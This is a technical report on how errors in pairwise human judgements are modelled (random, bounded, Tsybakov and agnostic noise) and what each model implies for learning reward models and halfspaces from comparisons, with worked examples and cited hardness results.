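# Agnostic noise in pairwise human judgements, and how learning from comparisons differs from learning under bounded noise

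## How a judge of pairs can be wrong: the noise models

In learning from pairwise comparisons, a machine learning program is trained on answers to the question "which of these two is better?", asked about many pairs. This is useful when people find it hard to score one item but easy to compare two. For example, a doctor may need expensive or risky tests to say exactly how ill one patient is, but have little trouble saying which of two patients is worse off. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons*, give this example as one reason for studying the subject. Another comes from materials science, where an expert can often say which of two sets of conditions looks more promising before anyone has run the expensive experiment. A program can use such answers to build a ranking, or to learn a rule that predicts the answer for pairs nobody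 has compared.

The doctor will sometimes pick the wrong patient. Learning theorists call whoever or whatever answers the question the comparison oracle, and despite the name, it can be wrong. What a program can learn depends on both how many mistakes the oracle makes and which pairs it gets wrong, and the second often matters more.

The same question is now part of how companies train chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic method in three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They then show people a prompt with two answers, ask which answer is better, and use the choices to fit a reward model, a function that takes any prompt and answer and returns a score. Finally, the language model, called the "policy" in reinforcement learning, generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and an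 algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

No person looks at most of those new answers. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), an early demonstration of the method, Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked contractors to compare clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. The contractors took three to five seconds over a typical pair, and their feedback covered less than 1% of what the trained agents did. The fitted reward function supplied feedback on the rest. So if the judges are wrong about some kind of pair and the reward model learns their mistake, the policy is trained on that mistake too.

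### Two error rates and four models

Write p for a pair of items, one of which is truly better. The pair error rate η(p) is the probability that the oracle names the worse item when someone asks about p. The total error rate ν is the average of η(p) over the distribution from which the pairs come:

ν = E[η(p)]

If half of the pairs are easy, with an error rate of 2%, and half are hard, with an error rate of 18%, then the average error rate ν is 10%. It is also 10% if the oracle is always right on nine pairs out of ten and always wrong on the tenth, so ν alone is not enough to tell these two oracles apart. A noise model restricts the individual rates η(p), and some models restrict them more than others.

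All of this assumes that there is a right answer. That seems reasonable for two patients, but less so for two chatbot answers, since one user may want a short reply and another a long one. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, object that the standard way of fitting scores to comparisons treats real differences of taste as noise around a shared ranking. The definitions below assume a right answer exists and do not specify who decides what it is.

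The table gives one example of each of four noise models. Its rows group the pairs by how far apart the two items are in quality, and its entries are pair error rates. Every column averages to the same ν.

| Pairs | Share of all pairs | Random classification noise | Bounded noise (limit 30%) | Tsybakov noise | Agnostic noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far apart | 10% | 10% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Clearly apart | 50% | 10% | 4% | 2% | 0% |
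| Close | 30% | 10% | 16% | 15% | 0% |
| Nearly tied | 10% | 10% | 30% | spread evenly from 40% to just under 50% | 0% |
| Total error rate ν | | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Random classification noise is the simplest of the four. Every pair has the same error rate:

η(p) = η for every p, with η < 1/2

Dana Angluin and Philip Laird introduced random classification noise in 1988, for ordinary labels rather than comparisons. All four models began that way, but they also apply to comparisons because a comparison is a label attached to a pair. Random classification noise would fit a judge who knows every right answer but occasionally presses the wrong button, but not a judge who finds some pairs harder than others.

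Bounded noise, also called Massart noise, lets the rates differ but puts a ceiling on them:

η(p) ≤ η_max for every p, with η_max < 1/2

Human experts find some cases harder than others, so a single noise rate for all cases is unrealistic, as Diochnos (2026) argues in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*. The usual reference for bounded noise is a 2006 paper by Pascal Massart and Élodie Nédélec, though Robert Sloan had studied the idea in 1988. Notation varies between papers. For example, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, use η for the probability that the label is 1, and write the same condition as |η − 1/2| ≥ γ, where γ equals 1/2 − η_max.

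The ceiling is awkward for comparisons, because some pairs are nearly tied and the answer on a near-tie is close to a coin toss. Tsybakov noise, which goes back to Enno Mammen and Alexandre Tsybakov in 1999, drops the ceiling and limits how common such pairs may be:

Pr[η(p) ≥ 1/2 − t] ≤ A · t^(α/(1−α)) for every t between 0 and 1/2

Here A is a positive constant and α lies between 0 and 1. The table's column satisfies the condition with A = 2 and α = 1/2, so the right-hand side is 2t. At most 20% of pairs may then have an error rate of 40% or more, and at most 2% may have a rate of 49% or more. A smaller α weakens the restriction. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) extends both conditions to comparisons. It builds on the intuition that the closer two items are, the noisier the comparison between them should be.

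In these three models the oracle is right more often than not on every pair. Agnostic noise gives that up. It limits only the average:

E[η(p)] ≤ ν, while each η(p) may be anything from 0 to 1

In the last column of the table, the oracle is always wrong on the pairs that are furthest apart, which should be the easiest, and always right on the rest. A doctor who judges patients by appearance would make a similar error, going wrong every time on those who look well but are dying, even though these are not close calls. Whether real judges behave like this has to be measured, and the report discusses this later.

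The name comes from work in 1992 by David Haussler and by Michael Kearns, Robert Schapire and Linda Sellie, and the original formulation does not mention errors. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) describes the agnostic setting as one where the examples and labels follow an arbitrary distribution, and the learner has to be nearly as accurate as the best classifier in some fixed class. To apply this to noisy judges, suppose that the best rule in the class is the true one. Its disagreement with the oracle's answers is then exactly ν, and the learner must come within some target accuracy ε of that. The learner is agnostic in that it assumes nothing about why the answers and the best rule disagree.

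Xu and colleagues gave a version for comparison oracles, where each item is truly positive or negative and the oracle says which of two is more likely to be positive. Their definition counts an answer as wrong only if one item is positive, the other is negative, and the oracle picks the negative one. They allow inconsistent answers, so the oracle may prefer a to b when asked in one order and b to a in the other, or prefer a to b, b to c and c to a.

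### Who chooses where the errors go

Agnostic noise is also called adversarial label noise. "Adversarial" here means that a guarantee must hold wherever the errors fall, even if nobody places them deliberately. Theorists also use the word for much weaker opponents, which causes some confusion. Under what Diochnos calls malicious classification noise, a coin with a fixed probability below 1/2 decides, for each example, whether the adversary can interfere, and the adversary then chooses whether to flip the label. The chance of an error on any pair is therefore at most that fixed probability, which makes this model similar to bounded noise and very different from agnostic noise, where errors can be concentrated on chosen pairs.

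*How to Design Robust Algorithms using Noisy Comparison Oracle*, a 2021 paper on algorithms that can only compare values, describes another weak adversary. In one of the paper's two noise models, the adversary can choose the oracle's answer, but only when the two values are within a factor of 1 + μ of each other. Even if the oracle is wrong every time on such a pair, the damage is limited because the items are nearly equal. Agnostic noise can also cause errors on pairs whose values are far apart.

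Under agnostic noise, an honest process draws the pairs, and only the answers can be false. In stronger noise models, the adversary can alter whole records, the pair as well as the answer. Nader Bshouty, Nadav Eiron and Eyal Kushilevitz studied a severe form in 2002, in which the adversary inspects the finished dataset and replaces the records of its choice, up to a fixed limit. In an older form, due to Leslie Valiant, the adversary can tamper only with records selected at random, but it can replace them with any others.

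Even the older form is very harmful, and Diochnos presents a short proof, after Kearns and Ming Li, that a learner can tolerate very little of it. Suppose the learner must reach an error below ε. Let one case, u, make up a share 1 − ε of the honest data and another case, v, the remaining ε. Two candidate rules give u the same label and v different labels, so the learner must find the correct label for v. With probability η, the adversary gets to act and submits v with the wrong label. True records of v then arrive at the rate (1 − η)ε and false ones at the rate η. When η = ε/(1 + ε), the two rates are equal, so the data look exactly the same whichever rule is true, and collecting more data does not help.

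For ε = 10% the fatal rate is about 9.1%. Diochnos shows that if the adversary had the same random chances but could change only the label, a learner with enough data and a known upper limit on the noise could cope with any rate below 1/2. The whole-record adversary does more damage because v is rare and this adversary can create more examples of it. In preference data, a label-only adversary can misjudge an unusual pair when it comes up, while a whole-record adversary can fill the dataset with invented comparisons of that pair. Some work on reward learning assumes the whole-record kind, so it matters which model a theorem is about, even when two papers both describe "10% corruption".

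### The Bradley-Terry model as a noise model

Most reward models rest on a different-looking assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every item has a score r, and the probability of preferring one item depends only on the difference between the two scores:

Pr[a preferred to b] = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

This can be read as a noise model by taking the item with the higher score as the truly better one. If g is the gap between the scores, the oracle errs with probability

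η(p) = σ(−g) = 1/(1 + e^g)

The error rate is 47.5% at a gap of 0.1, 27% at a gap of 1, under 5% at a gap of 3 and under 1% at a gap of 5. It rises towards 1/2 as the gap shrinks to zero, but never exceeds 1/2.

So the Bradley-Terry model is not bounded noise in general. To keep every error rate at or below a ceiling η_max, every score gap must be at least ln((1 − η_max)/η_max). For the 30% ceiling in the table, the scores of any two compared items must differ by at least about 0.85, which is a strong requirement for a set of chatbot answers. Hanneke and colleagues make this point about logistic models of ordinary labels, where bounded noise requires all data points to be at least a minimum distance from the boundary, whereas Tsybakov noise requires only that few of them lie close to it.

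In a comparison, an error rate of at least 1/2 − t means a gap of at most ln((1 + 2t)/(1 − 2t)), which is roughly 4t when t is small. If the share of pairs with a gap below g grows at most in proportion to g, then the share of pairs with error rates within t of 1/2 grows at most in proportion to t, which is Tsybakov noise with α = 1/2. A large concentration of near-ties would break the condition, or at least require a smaller α.

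Replacing the logistic curve changes little. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) studies a general family of models in which the judge sees each item's true utility plus random noise. Logistic noise in the difference between the two items gives the Bradley-Terry model, and Gaussian noise gives the Thurstone-Mosteller model, an older standard in psychology. In both, the chance of a wrong answer is below 1/2 whenever the utilities differ and approaches 1/2 as the difference shrinks to zero.

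The Bradley-Terry model may underestimate errors when the gap is large, since it implies that people almost never make them. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed a 10% chance that their contractors answer at random. Half of those random answers are wrong, so the error rate on a pair becomes 0.05 + 0.9σ(−g), which stays above 5% however large the gap is. This is a sensible way to model slips of attention, but the error rate still cannot exceed 1/2.

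That ceiling matters for what a fitted reward model does with a shared mistake. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, analyse the usual fitting method, which chooses scores to minimise the average of

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where x is the prompt, y⁺ the answer that the judge chose and y⁻ the one that the judge rejected. They prove that this amounts to bringing the model's preference probabilities as close as possible to the observed ones, with closeness measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If some set of scores reproduces the observed preferences exactly, the best fit will reproduce them.

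The Bradley-Terry model fits the judges' preferences whether or not they are correct. If 90% of judges choose the worse of two answers, and no other comparisons offset their choices, the fit gives the worse answer a score about 2.2 higher. The model cannot represent a pair that most judges get wrong, because it treats whichever answer they usually choose as the better one.

### Asking again

The natural remedy for an unreliable judge is to ask the same question several times and take the majority answer. Whether this works depends on how the judge responds to the repeated question, which η(p) alone does not determine.

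An error is fresh if it is drawn independently each time the comparison is repeated. Aiyer and Shao assume fresh errors when they model one user's repeated comparisons as independent Bradley-Terry draws. An error is persistent if repeating the comparison reproduces it. The 2021 paper on comparison oracles includes a model of persistent errors, in which each comparison is wrong with some fixed probability below 1/2 and repeating the query always returns the first answer. Asking other people can help if the persistent errors belong to one person, but not if the error is systematic, meaning that most judges share it on a recognisable kind of pair.

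With 100 items, there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. Suppose the total error rate is 10% because each answer is wrong independently with probability 10%. With one answer per pair, about 495 pairs are wrong in expectation. Taking a majority vote over three answers per pair reduces this to about 139, and five answers reduce it to about 42. With fifteen answers per pair, or 74,250 in total, the majority is wrong only if at least eight answers are wrong, which has a probability of about 0.0000336. The expected number of wrong pairs is then only about 0.17.

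Suppose instead that the oracle always misjudges 495 particular pairs and judges the rest correctly. The total error rate is still 10%. The same 495 pairs are wrong whether we ask about each pair once, fifteen times or a million times, and the extra votes only make the wrong answers look more certain.

If the learner goes by majority vote, an oracle with a 10% error rate can do more damage by being wrong slightly more than half of the time on many pairs than by always being wrong on fewer. The majority will still eventually settle on the wrong side of each of those pairs. With a pair error rate of 51% on 970 pairs and no errors elsewhere, ν is just under 10%, and with enough votes nearly all of those 970 pairs end up wrong. Diochnos gives a similar example about deliberate tampering, in which an adversary who can flip only a limited share of labels spoils nearly twice the area by flipping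 barely more than half of the labels in each chosen region instead of all of them.

Near-ties look similar until there are enough answers. On a pair with an error rate of 45%, a majority of fifteen fresh answers is still wrong about 35% of the time. But the majority eventually becomes correct as more answers are added, and under the Bradley-Terry model a mistake on such a pair confuses two items of nearly equal score. Few datasets would allow the test. Aiyer and Shao cite a release from LM Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two chatbots. It has 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes each.

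Persistent errors are less of a problem if they are scattered at random. Each of the 100 items takes part in 99 pairs, of which about ten would be wrong, so counting wins still gives roughly the right order, even though asking again cannot correct any individual pair. Under agnostic noise, however, the errors can be concentrated. Only 485 pairs involve any of the five worst items. If the oracle reverses exactly those pairs, counting wins ranks the worst item first, although the total error rate is 9.8%.

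## Proofs about predicting comparisons: what can be learned under each model

Suppose a learner has a large set of comparisons and must produce a rule, h, that predicts which item is better in pairs that nobody has compared. The true error of h is the share of pairs on which it picks the worse item. The learner never sees the right answers, so it can measure only the observed error, which is the share of pairs on which h disagrees with the oracle. How much a low observed error guarantees about the true error varies a great deal between noise models.

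### From observed error to true error

Take a single pair p. If h is right about p, it disagrees with the oracle only when the oracle errs, which has probability η(p). If h is wrong about p, it disagrees when the oracle is right, which has probability 1 − η(p). A mistake by h therefore raises the chance of a disagreement by 1 − 2η(p). Averaging over all pairs gives

observed error of h = ν + E[(1 − 2η(p)) · 1{h is wrong on p}]

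where 1{...} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the oracle is always right on a pair, the weight 1 − 2η(p) is 1 and a mistake there shows up in full. If the oracle tosses a coin, the weight is zero and the mistake is invisible. If the oracle is always wrong, the weight is −1, and the mistake makes h look better than it is.

Under random classification noise the weight is the same everywhere, so

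observed error = η + (1 − 2η) × true error

With η = 20%, a perfect rule has an observed error of 20%, and a rule with 5% true error has an observed error of 23%. The noise shrinks the differences between rules, so the learner needs more data to detect them. It doesn't change their order, so the rule with the lowest observed error is still the best one.

Under bounded noise the weights vary, but none is smaller than 1 − 2η_max. Call the amount by which a rule's observed error exceeds ν its excess. Then

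true error ≤ excess / (1 − 2η_max)

The true rule still ranks first, but noise can change the order of imperfect rules. Suppose the oracle's error rate is at most 20% on any pair. A rule that errs on 3% of all pairs, all of which the oracle labels perfectly, has an excess error of 3 points. A rule that errs on 4% of all pairs, where the oracle has a 20% error rate, has an excess error of only 2.4 points.

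Tsybakov noise has no smallest weight, so the division is impossible, but a weaker bound still holds. Under the condition in the earlier table, at most a share 2t of pairs have error rates within t of 1/2. A rule's mistakes add least to the excess when they fall on the pairs with error rates closest to 1/2. Even then, if the rule errs on a share m of pairs, the weights on those pairs average at least m/2, so the excess is at least m²/2. An excess of 1% therefore allows a true error of up to about 14%. The bound shrinks to zero as the excess does, but halving the bound requires cutting the excess to a quarter.

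Under agnostic noise the weights can be negative, and only a cruder argument is left. When h is wrong about a pair, either it disagrees with the oracle or the oracle is wrong too. So the true error is at most the observed error plus ν. The true rule has an observed error of ν, which means that a learner within ε of the lowest observed error has at most ν + ε. Putting the two together,

true error ≤ 2ν + ε

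Suppose the oracle's error rate is at most 20% on every pair under bounded noise and 20% in total under agnostic noise. Suppose also that in both cases the learner's rule disagrees with the oracle 1 percentage point more often than the true rule does. Under bounded noise, the learner's true error is at most 0.01/0.6, or about 1.7%. Under agnostic noise, it can be as high as 41%. This happens when the oracle is always wrong on 20% of pairs and the learner's rule is wrong on all of those and on a further 21%. The learner's rule then disagrees with the oracle only on the further 21%, compared with 20% for the true rule, so no tighter proof could lower the 41% limit. More data can remove the 1-point excess in both cases, which lowers the limit to zero under bounded noise but only to 40% under agnostic noise.

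The agnostic bound is much better when ν is small. At a total error rate of 1%, it guarantees an error of at most 2% + ε without assuming anything about which pairs the judges get wrong.

### A floor under agnostic noise

The bound of 2ν + ε applies to a learner that minimises observed error. A different learner might do better, but no learner can guarantee a true error below ν if two of the possible true scoring rules differ on a fraction 2ν of pairs.

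We divide the pairs on which the two rules, A and B, differ into two halves, each with share ν. The oracle gives B's answers on the first half and A's on the second. On all other pairs, it gives the answer on which A and B agree.

The oracle is wrong only on the first half if A is the truth, and only on the second half if B is the truth, so its total error rate is ν in either case. Its answers are identical in the two cases, so the learner produces the same rule h. On each disputed pair, h contradicts either A or B, so its true errors under A and B add up to at least 2ν, and at least one of them is at least ν.

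Asking about more pairs or repeating questions does not help the learner. The construction is impossible under bounded noise, because the more frequent answer to every pair is the right one, so two different truths cannot produce the same answer frequencies.

Pairs of rules like A and B are easy to find. Suppose chatbot answers differ only in correctness and length, and the differences point equally often in every direction. Rule A rewards correctness alone. Rule B gives one point for each unit of correctness and 0.73 for each unit of length. The angle between the two sets of weights is 36 degrees, so the rules disagree on 36/180, or 20%, of pairs. An oracle with a 10% total error rate can then make it impossible to tell which rule is true. The same answers could come from judges who care only about correctness but are sometimes swayed by length, or from judges who value both but sometimes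 overlook length.

A learner that must output rule A or rule B does worse than the floor. Both rules disagree with the oracle on 10% of pairs, and whichever one the learner picks has a true error of 20% if the other is correct. A lookup table that copied every one of the oracle's answers would have a true error of only 10%. But it would be useless for a pair that nobody has compared, and its answers might form cycles, which no set of scores could reproduce.

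Theorists extend the argument by using many hidden choices instead of two. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), a paper on reward learning, does this to bound regret, the reward a policy loses by not choosing the best actions available. In each of many situations, a hidden sign determines which of two actions is better, and the data contain barely any information about it. For any learner, some setting of the signs makes the expected regret at least a quarter of the maximum. Since regret can never exceed the maximum, with that setting the learner must lose at least an eighth of it with probability at least 1/8. "Agnostic" in that theorem mainly means that the class of reward functions cannot represent the true reward exactly, so the difficulty has a different source, although the logic is the same.

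### Linear rewards are halfspaces

Much of what theorists know about noisy comparisons comes from results about halfspaces. The link is a linear reward, which multiplies each feature of an item by a weight and adds up the results:

r(x) = w · φ(x)

Here φ(x) is the list of the item's features and w the list of weights. Item x′ beats x when r(x′) − r(x) is positive, which is the same as

w · (φ(x′) − φ(x)) > 0

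So only the difference between the two items' features matters. If accuracy has weight 0.7 and clarity 0.3, and x′ is ahead by 0.2 on accuracy but behind by 0.4 on clarity, the weighted sum is 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.02 and x′ narrowly wins. Each difference is a point in space, and the pairs that x′ wins lie on one side of a plane through the origin. Learning to predict comparisons means finding that plane.

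Ge and colleagues used this link to work out what a learner can do when pairs are drawn independently from some distribution. Their features lie between 0 and 1, and their weights are non-negative and add up to 1. They measure error against the true utility rather than the noisy answers. They call a problem efficiently learnable if the number of comparisons needed grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of features m, 1/ε and 1/δ, where δ is the allowed probability of failure.

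Without noise the problem is easy. On the order of (m + log(1/δ))/ε comparisons are enough, whatever the distribution of pairs. With 50 features, a 1% error and 95% confidence, that is about 5,300 comparisons, times some constant.

The noise-free case does not require a linear reward. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) turns any class of reward functions that mark answers as good or bad into a class of comparison rules. Two good answers, or two bad ones, give no comparison. If only a share μ of pairs has a definite winner, only that share of the learner's examples is useful, but the learner can also make mistakes only on that share. These two effects cancel in noise-free learning, where error is inversely proportional to the number of examples.

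Bradley-Terry noise makes efficient learning impossible if the distribution of pairs can be anything. Ge and colleagues prove this with a distribution that contains a single pair, so close to a tie that its error rate is within e^(−1/ε) of 1/2, where ε is the target error. To find out which answer is slightly more common, the learner needs a number of comparisons that grows at least in proportion to e^(1/ε), apart from logarithmic factors. This factor is about 22,000 for a target error of 10% and 485 million for 5%. The same proof covers every noise model in which the error rate approaches 1/2 smoothly as a pair gets closer to a tie.

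This failure would hardly matter to someone who wanted a useful reward model, because the two items the learner confuses are almost equally good. It sounds serious because the error measure gives this mistake the same weight as confusing the best item with the worst.

Efficient learning is possible again if the distribution is well-behaved, roughly meaning that it has thin tails, no dense clumps and no holes near the centre. Ge and colleagues apply an existing algorithm for learning halfspaces under Tsybakov noise. It needs a polynomial number of comparisons, with an exponent that grows like 1/α. They then show that the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone-Mosteller models meet the Tsybakov condition. Their proof for Bradley-Terry bounds the inverse of the logistic curve from the wrong side, but it is easy to repair. Bradley-Terry noise meets the condition unless near-ties are heavily concentrated,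 and a well-behaved distribution rules that out.

Recovering the weights is also a different task from predicting comparisons, and noise can make it easier. Suppose that in every pair one item is ahead on all features. Any non-negative weights then give the same answers, so even perfect answers provide no information about the weights. Under Bradley-Terry noise, the frequency of each answer provides that information. If 73% of answers favour one item, its score is higher by about 1, and enough different score gaps determine the weights. Ge and colleagues cite an earlier result that the error of the usual fitting method then falls in proportion to √(m/n) for n comparisons, provided that the pairs vary enough in every direction. The frequencies are informative only because the model assumes a link between score gaps and error rates. Under agnostic noise, a 73% majority could come from a gap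 of any size in either direction.

Ge and colleagues also let the learner choose its pairs. Without noise, it can find the weights by binary search, using each answer to discard about half of the remaining possibilities. This takes on the order of m · log(√m/ε) queries. With noise, it repeats each query many times and takes the majority answer. If the vote is nearly even, it concludes that the true weights lie close to the dividing plane and stops searching in that direction. The method is formally efficient, but for 50 features, a target of 0.01 and standard Bradley-Terry noise, the formula gives more than 31 million repetitions per query, before a logarithmic factor. The number is so large partly because utilities between 0 and 1 are small next to standard logistic noise. The method also requires a fresh error on each repetition, because if an early query kept getting the same wrong answer,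 the learner would discard the half that contains the true weights.

### What an algorithm can find in reasonable time

The error bounds assume that the learner can find a rule with nearly the lowest observed error. For halfspaces with many features, that search may be computationally infeasible even when the data contain enough information. The table shows the observed error that a learner can guarantee, where opt is the lowest observed error of any halfspace. "Polynomial time" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features and of 1/ε.

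| Noise model | Unlimited time | Polynomial time, arbitrary inputs | Polynomial time, well-behaved inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | opt + ε | opt + ε | opt + ε |
| Bounded noise | opt + ε | η_max + ε | opt + ε |
| Agnostic noise | opt + ε | barely better than guessing | a constant multiple of opt, plus ε |

A polynomial-time algorithm for learning under random classification noise has existed since the 1990s. Robert Sloan posed the problem of learning under bounded noise in 1988, for rules simpler than halfspaces. For three decades, nobody could solve even a very mild version, which was to find a rule with 49% error given 1% bounded noise. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) gave the first efficient algorithm for learning halfspaces under bounded noise with any distribution of inputs.

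Learners usually fit a halfspace by minimising a convex penalty, a bowl-shaped function with no false minima, because the number of mistakes is hard to minimise directly. Under random noise this works when no point lies too close to the plane, because the noise's effect on the expected penalty at each point is known. Under bounded noise that effect is unknown, since the noise rate differs from point to point. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that for any convex penalty there are cases in which the best fit is not usefully better than guessing, even if no point lies close to the plane. The logistic loss that developers use to fit Bradley-Terry reward models is a convex penalty. So if the reward is linear and the judges' error rates do not follow the Bradley-Terry curve, the standard method has no worst-case guarantee, even when most judges are right about every pair.

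Their algorithm also minimises a convex penalty, but it trusts the result only in part. On a point x, the expected penalty of a candidate w is

(err(w, x) − λ) · |w · x|

where err(w, x) is the chance that w disagrees with the label and λ is set close to η_max. They show that somewhere away from the candidate plane there is a region in which the observed error is at most η_max + ε. The algorithm finds the region, fixes its answers there, removes those points and starts again on the rest.

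The output is a list of halfspaces to try in order, which works for classifying points, but its predictions for comparisons can be cyclic. Suppose the list predicts a win for the item ahead on feature 1 if the lead is at least 1, and otherwise for the item ahead on feature 2. Take a = (0, 2), b = (0.6, 1) and c = (1.2, 0). Then a beats b and b beats c on feature 2, but c beats a on feature 1, and no reward function can reproduce that cycle.

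Later algorithms return a single halfspace, and so a usable linear reward. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Zarifis, 2025) and *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues, 2025) independently reached nearly the same result. Both assume a margin, meaning that no point lies within a distance γ of the true plane. Their algorithms need about 1/(γ²ε²) examples, while the best earlier method that returned a single halfspace needed 1/(γ⁴ε³). For γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, leaving out constants and logarithms, that is a million examples instead of ten billion. With unlimited computing time, about 1/((1 − 2η_max)γ²ε) would be enough, or roughly 17,000 when η_max is 20%. Without noise the figure would be 10,000, so bounded noise requires little extra data but much more computation.

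A margin rules out near-ties, which limits how well these results describe human comparisons. However, Chandrasekaran and colleagues' second algorithm covers one case close to reward modelling. It allows a different noise limit for each point, given by a known curve that falls with distance from the plane. If the curve is logistic, this describes a judge who errs on each pair at most as often as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. The algorithm guarantees an observed error at most ε above the average that the curve allows, and the number of examples it needs rises to about 1/(γ²ε⁴).

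None of these efficient algorithms guarantees opt + ε, and there is strong evidence that no efficient algorithm can on arbitrary inputs. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020) provides part of that evidence, for algorithms that use the data only through approximate averages, as most known learning algorithms can. The efficient guarantee is much weaker than opt + ε when the noise limit is well above the average noise rate. For the bounded-noise oracle in the earlier table, with a limit of 30% and a total error rate of 10%, the efficient algorithms guarantee an observed error of 30% + ε, which allows a true error of up to 40% + ε. A learner with unlimited time could ignore the limit and use the agnostic bound to guarantee a true error of at most 20% + ε.

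Learning is far harder under agnostic noise. In *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces*, Daniely (2015) shows that no polynomial-time learner can be sure of noticeably beating a coin toss, even when some halfspace errs on at most a tiny share of points, say one in a thousand. This holds even if the learner may output something other than a halfspace. The proof relies on an unproven but well-studied assumption about random K-XOR formulas, which are long lists of constraints that each fix whether an odd or even number of K yes/no variables are true. In a random formula, any choice of values satisfies only about half of the constraints. The assumption is that no fast algorithm can tell such a formula from one in which some choice satisfies nearly all of them. Daniely converts formulas into labelled points, so that the first kind gives labels no better than coin tosses and the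 second gives labels that a halfspace fits almost perfectly. A fast learner that beat guessing on the second kind could therefore be used to tell the two apart, which would contradict the assumption.

Daniely's hardness result also applies to comparisons. The points in it are lists of +1s and −1s. Any such list is the difference between two items with yes/no features, where the first item has exactly the features marked +1 and the second has exactly those marked −1. So every hard halfspace problem is also a problem of learning a linear reward from comparisons, as long as the reward can penalise some features. Dropping near-ties would not help, because Daniely also proves a version with a margin.

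Efficient learning is still possible if the noise is rare enough. If noise-free learning takes m examples and the error rate is far below 1/m, the sample will probably contain no errors. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) shows that a learner can tolerate a slightly higher rate, of order log(m)/m or ε, whichever is smaller, even when an adversary inspects the dataset and replaces whole records. For the 5,300 comparisons in the example above, the tolerable rate would be about 0.16%, again ignoring constants.

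The other option is to assume well-behaved inputs. If the points follow a Gaussian distribution, polynomial-time algorithms can reach a constant multiple of opt. The constant matters, since a factor of five would turn an opt of 10% into 50%. The stronger guarantee of opt + ε looks unattainable. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, show that no polynomial-time algorithm can get within 1/(log d)^(1/2+c) of opt for d features and any c > 0. They assume that Learning With Errors, the problem of detecting a hidden solution to linear equations with small random errors, is hard enough. Earlier work had shown this only for halfspaces in general, and Huang and Juba extend it to halfspaces whose boundaries pass through the origin, the case that applies to linear rewards. In their hard cases, the best halfspace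 is only modestly better than a coin toss, so the result doesn't rule out good performance when opt is small.

### Choosing the questions

A learner that chooses its own comparisons can often learn from far fewer of them. For a linear reward, asking for a point's label is the same as asking for the comparison whose feature difference is that point, so results on active learning of halfspaces apply directly. *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (2012) covers a family of bell-shaped distributions that includes the Gaussian. Under bounded noise, a learner with d features and a target error of ε needs about d · log(1/ε) labels if it chooses the points and d/ε if it does not. For 50 features and a 1% target error, that is 230 labels compared with 5,000, ignoring constants.

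*Improved Algorithms for Efficient Active Learning Halfspaces with Massart and Tsybakov noise* (2021) gives an efficient algorithm for well-behaved inputs. The number of queries it needs grows with 1/(1 − 2η_max)², where η_max is the limit on the noise. This factor is about 2.8 for a limit of 20% and 100 for a limit of 45%. If only s of the features matter, the number of queries is proportional to s, with only logarithmic factors in the full number of features.

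Under agnostic noise, a learner loses most of the benefit of choosing its own questions. In *Robust Interactive Learning*, Balcan and Hanneke (2011) allowed the learner a stronger kind of question, such as showing the oracle a set of images and asking it to point to a house if there is one. They proved that a learner still needs about dν²/ε² such queries to get within ε of the best observed error. With d = 50 and ν = 10%, that is 5,000 queries for an ε of 1% and 500,000 for an ε of 0.1%. Learning from randomly chosen examples takes about dν/ε² examples, so choosing the questions reduces the number only by a factor of 1/ν. With ordinary label requests under bounded noise, by contrast, active learning needs essentially the same number of labels as it does without noise.

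The lower bound of Balcan and Hanneke builds on a hard case from earlier work on label requests. A version for comparisons has 50 kinds of pair, one of which is common and always gets the right answer. The other 49 kinds make up a small part of the distribution, and the oracle gives the better answer on them only slightly more than half of the time. With ν = 10% and ε = 1%, these 49 kinds make up 24% of pairs and have an error rate of about 42%. The learner must ask about each of them on the order of a hundred times to find out which answer is more common. The more common answer is always the better one in this example, but agnostic learning still takes many queries because the oracle's answers on some pairs are nearly random. Pairs that the oracle reliably gets wrong, as in the construction with A and B, limit accuracy however many queries the learner makes.

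In a 2024 conference paper, *Active Classification with Few Queries under Misspecification*, Kontonis, Ma and Tzamos looked for questions that are more useful when labels are noisy. Earlier work used questions such as "is there a positive example in this region?", which work well only if the labels are clean. If 10% of labels are wrong, a region of 50 negative points has a 99.5% chance of containing at least one point mislabelled as positive, so the answer is almost always yes. They replaced these questions with threshold statistical queries, in which the learner chooses a function of each point and its label and asks whether the total over the dataset reaches some threshold. For example, it can ask whether a proposed halfspace disagrees with the labels on at least 300 of 1,000 points.

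Unlike a pairwise comparison, a threshold query summarises the labels of a whole dataset, and someone who has judged only a few pairs could not answer it. The results therefore do not establish how many comparisons human judges would have to make. They show that the gap between bounded and agnostic noise persists even when the learner can ask much more powerful questions.

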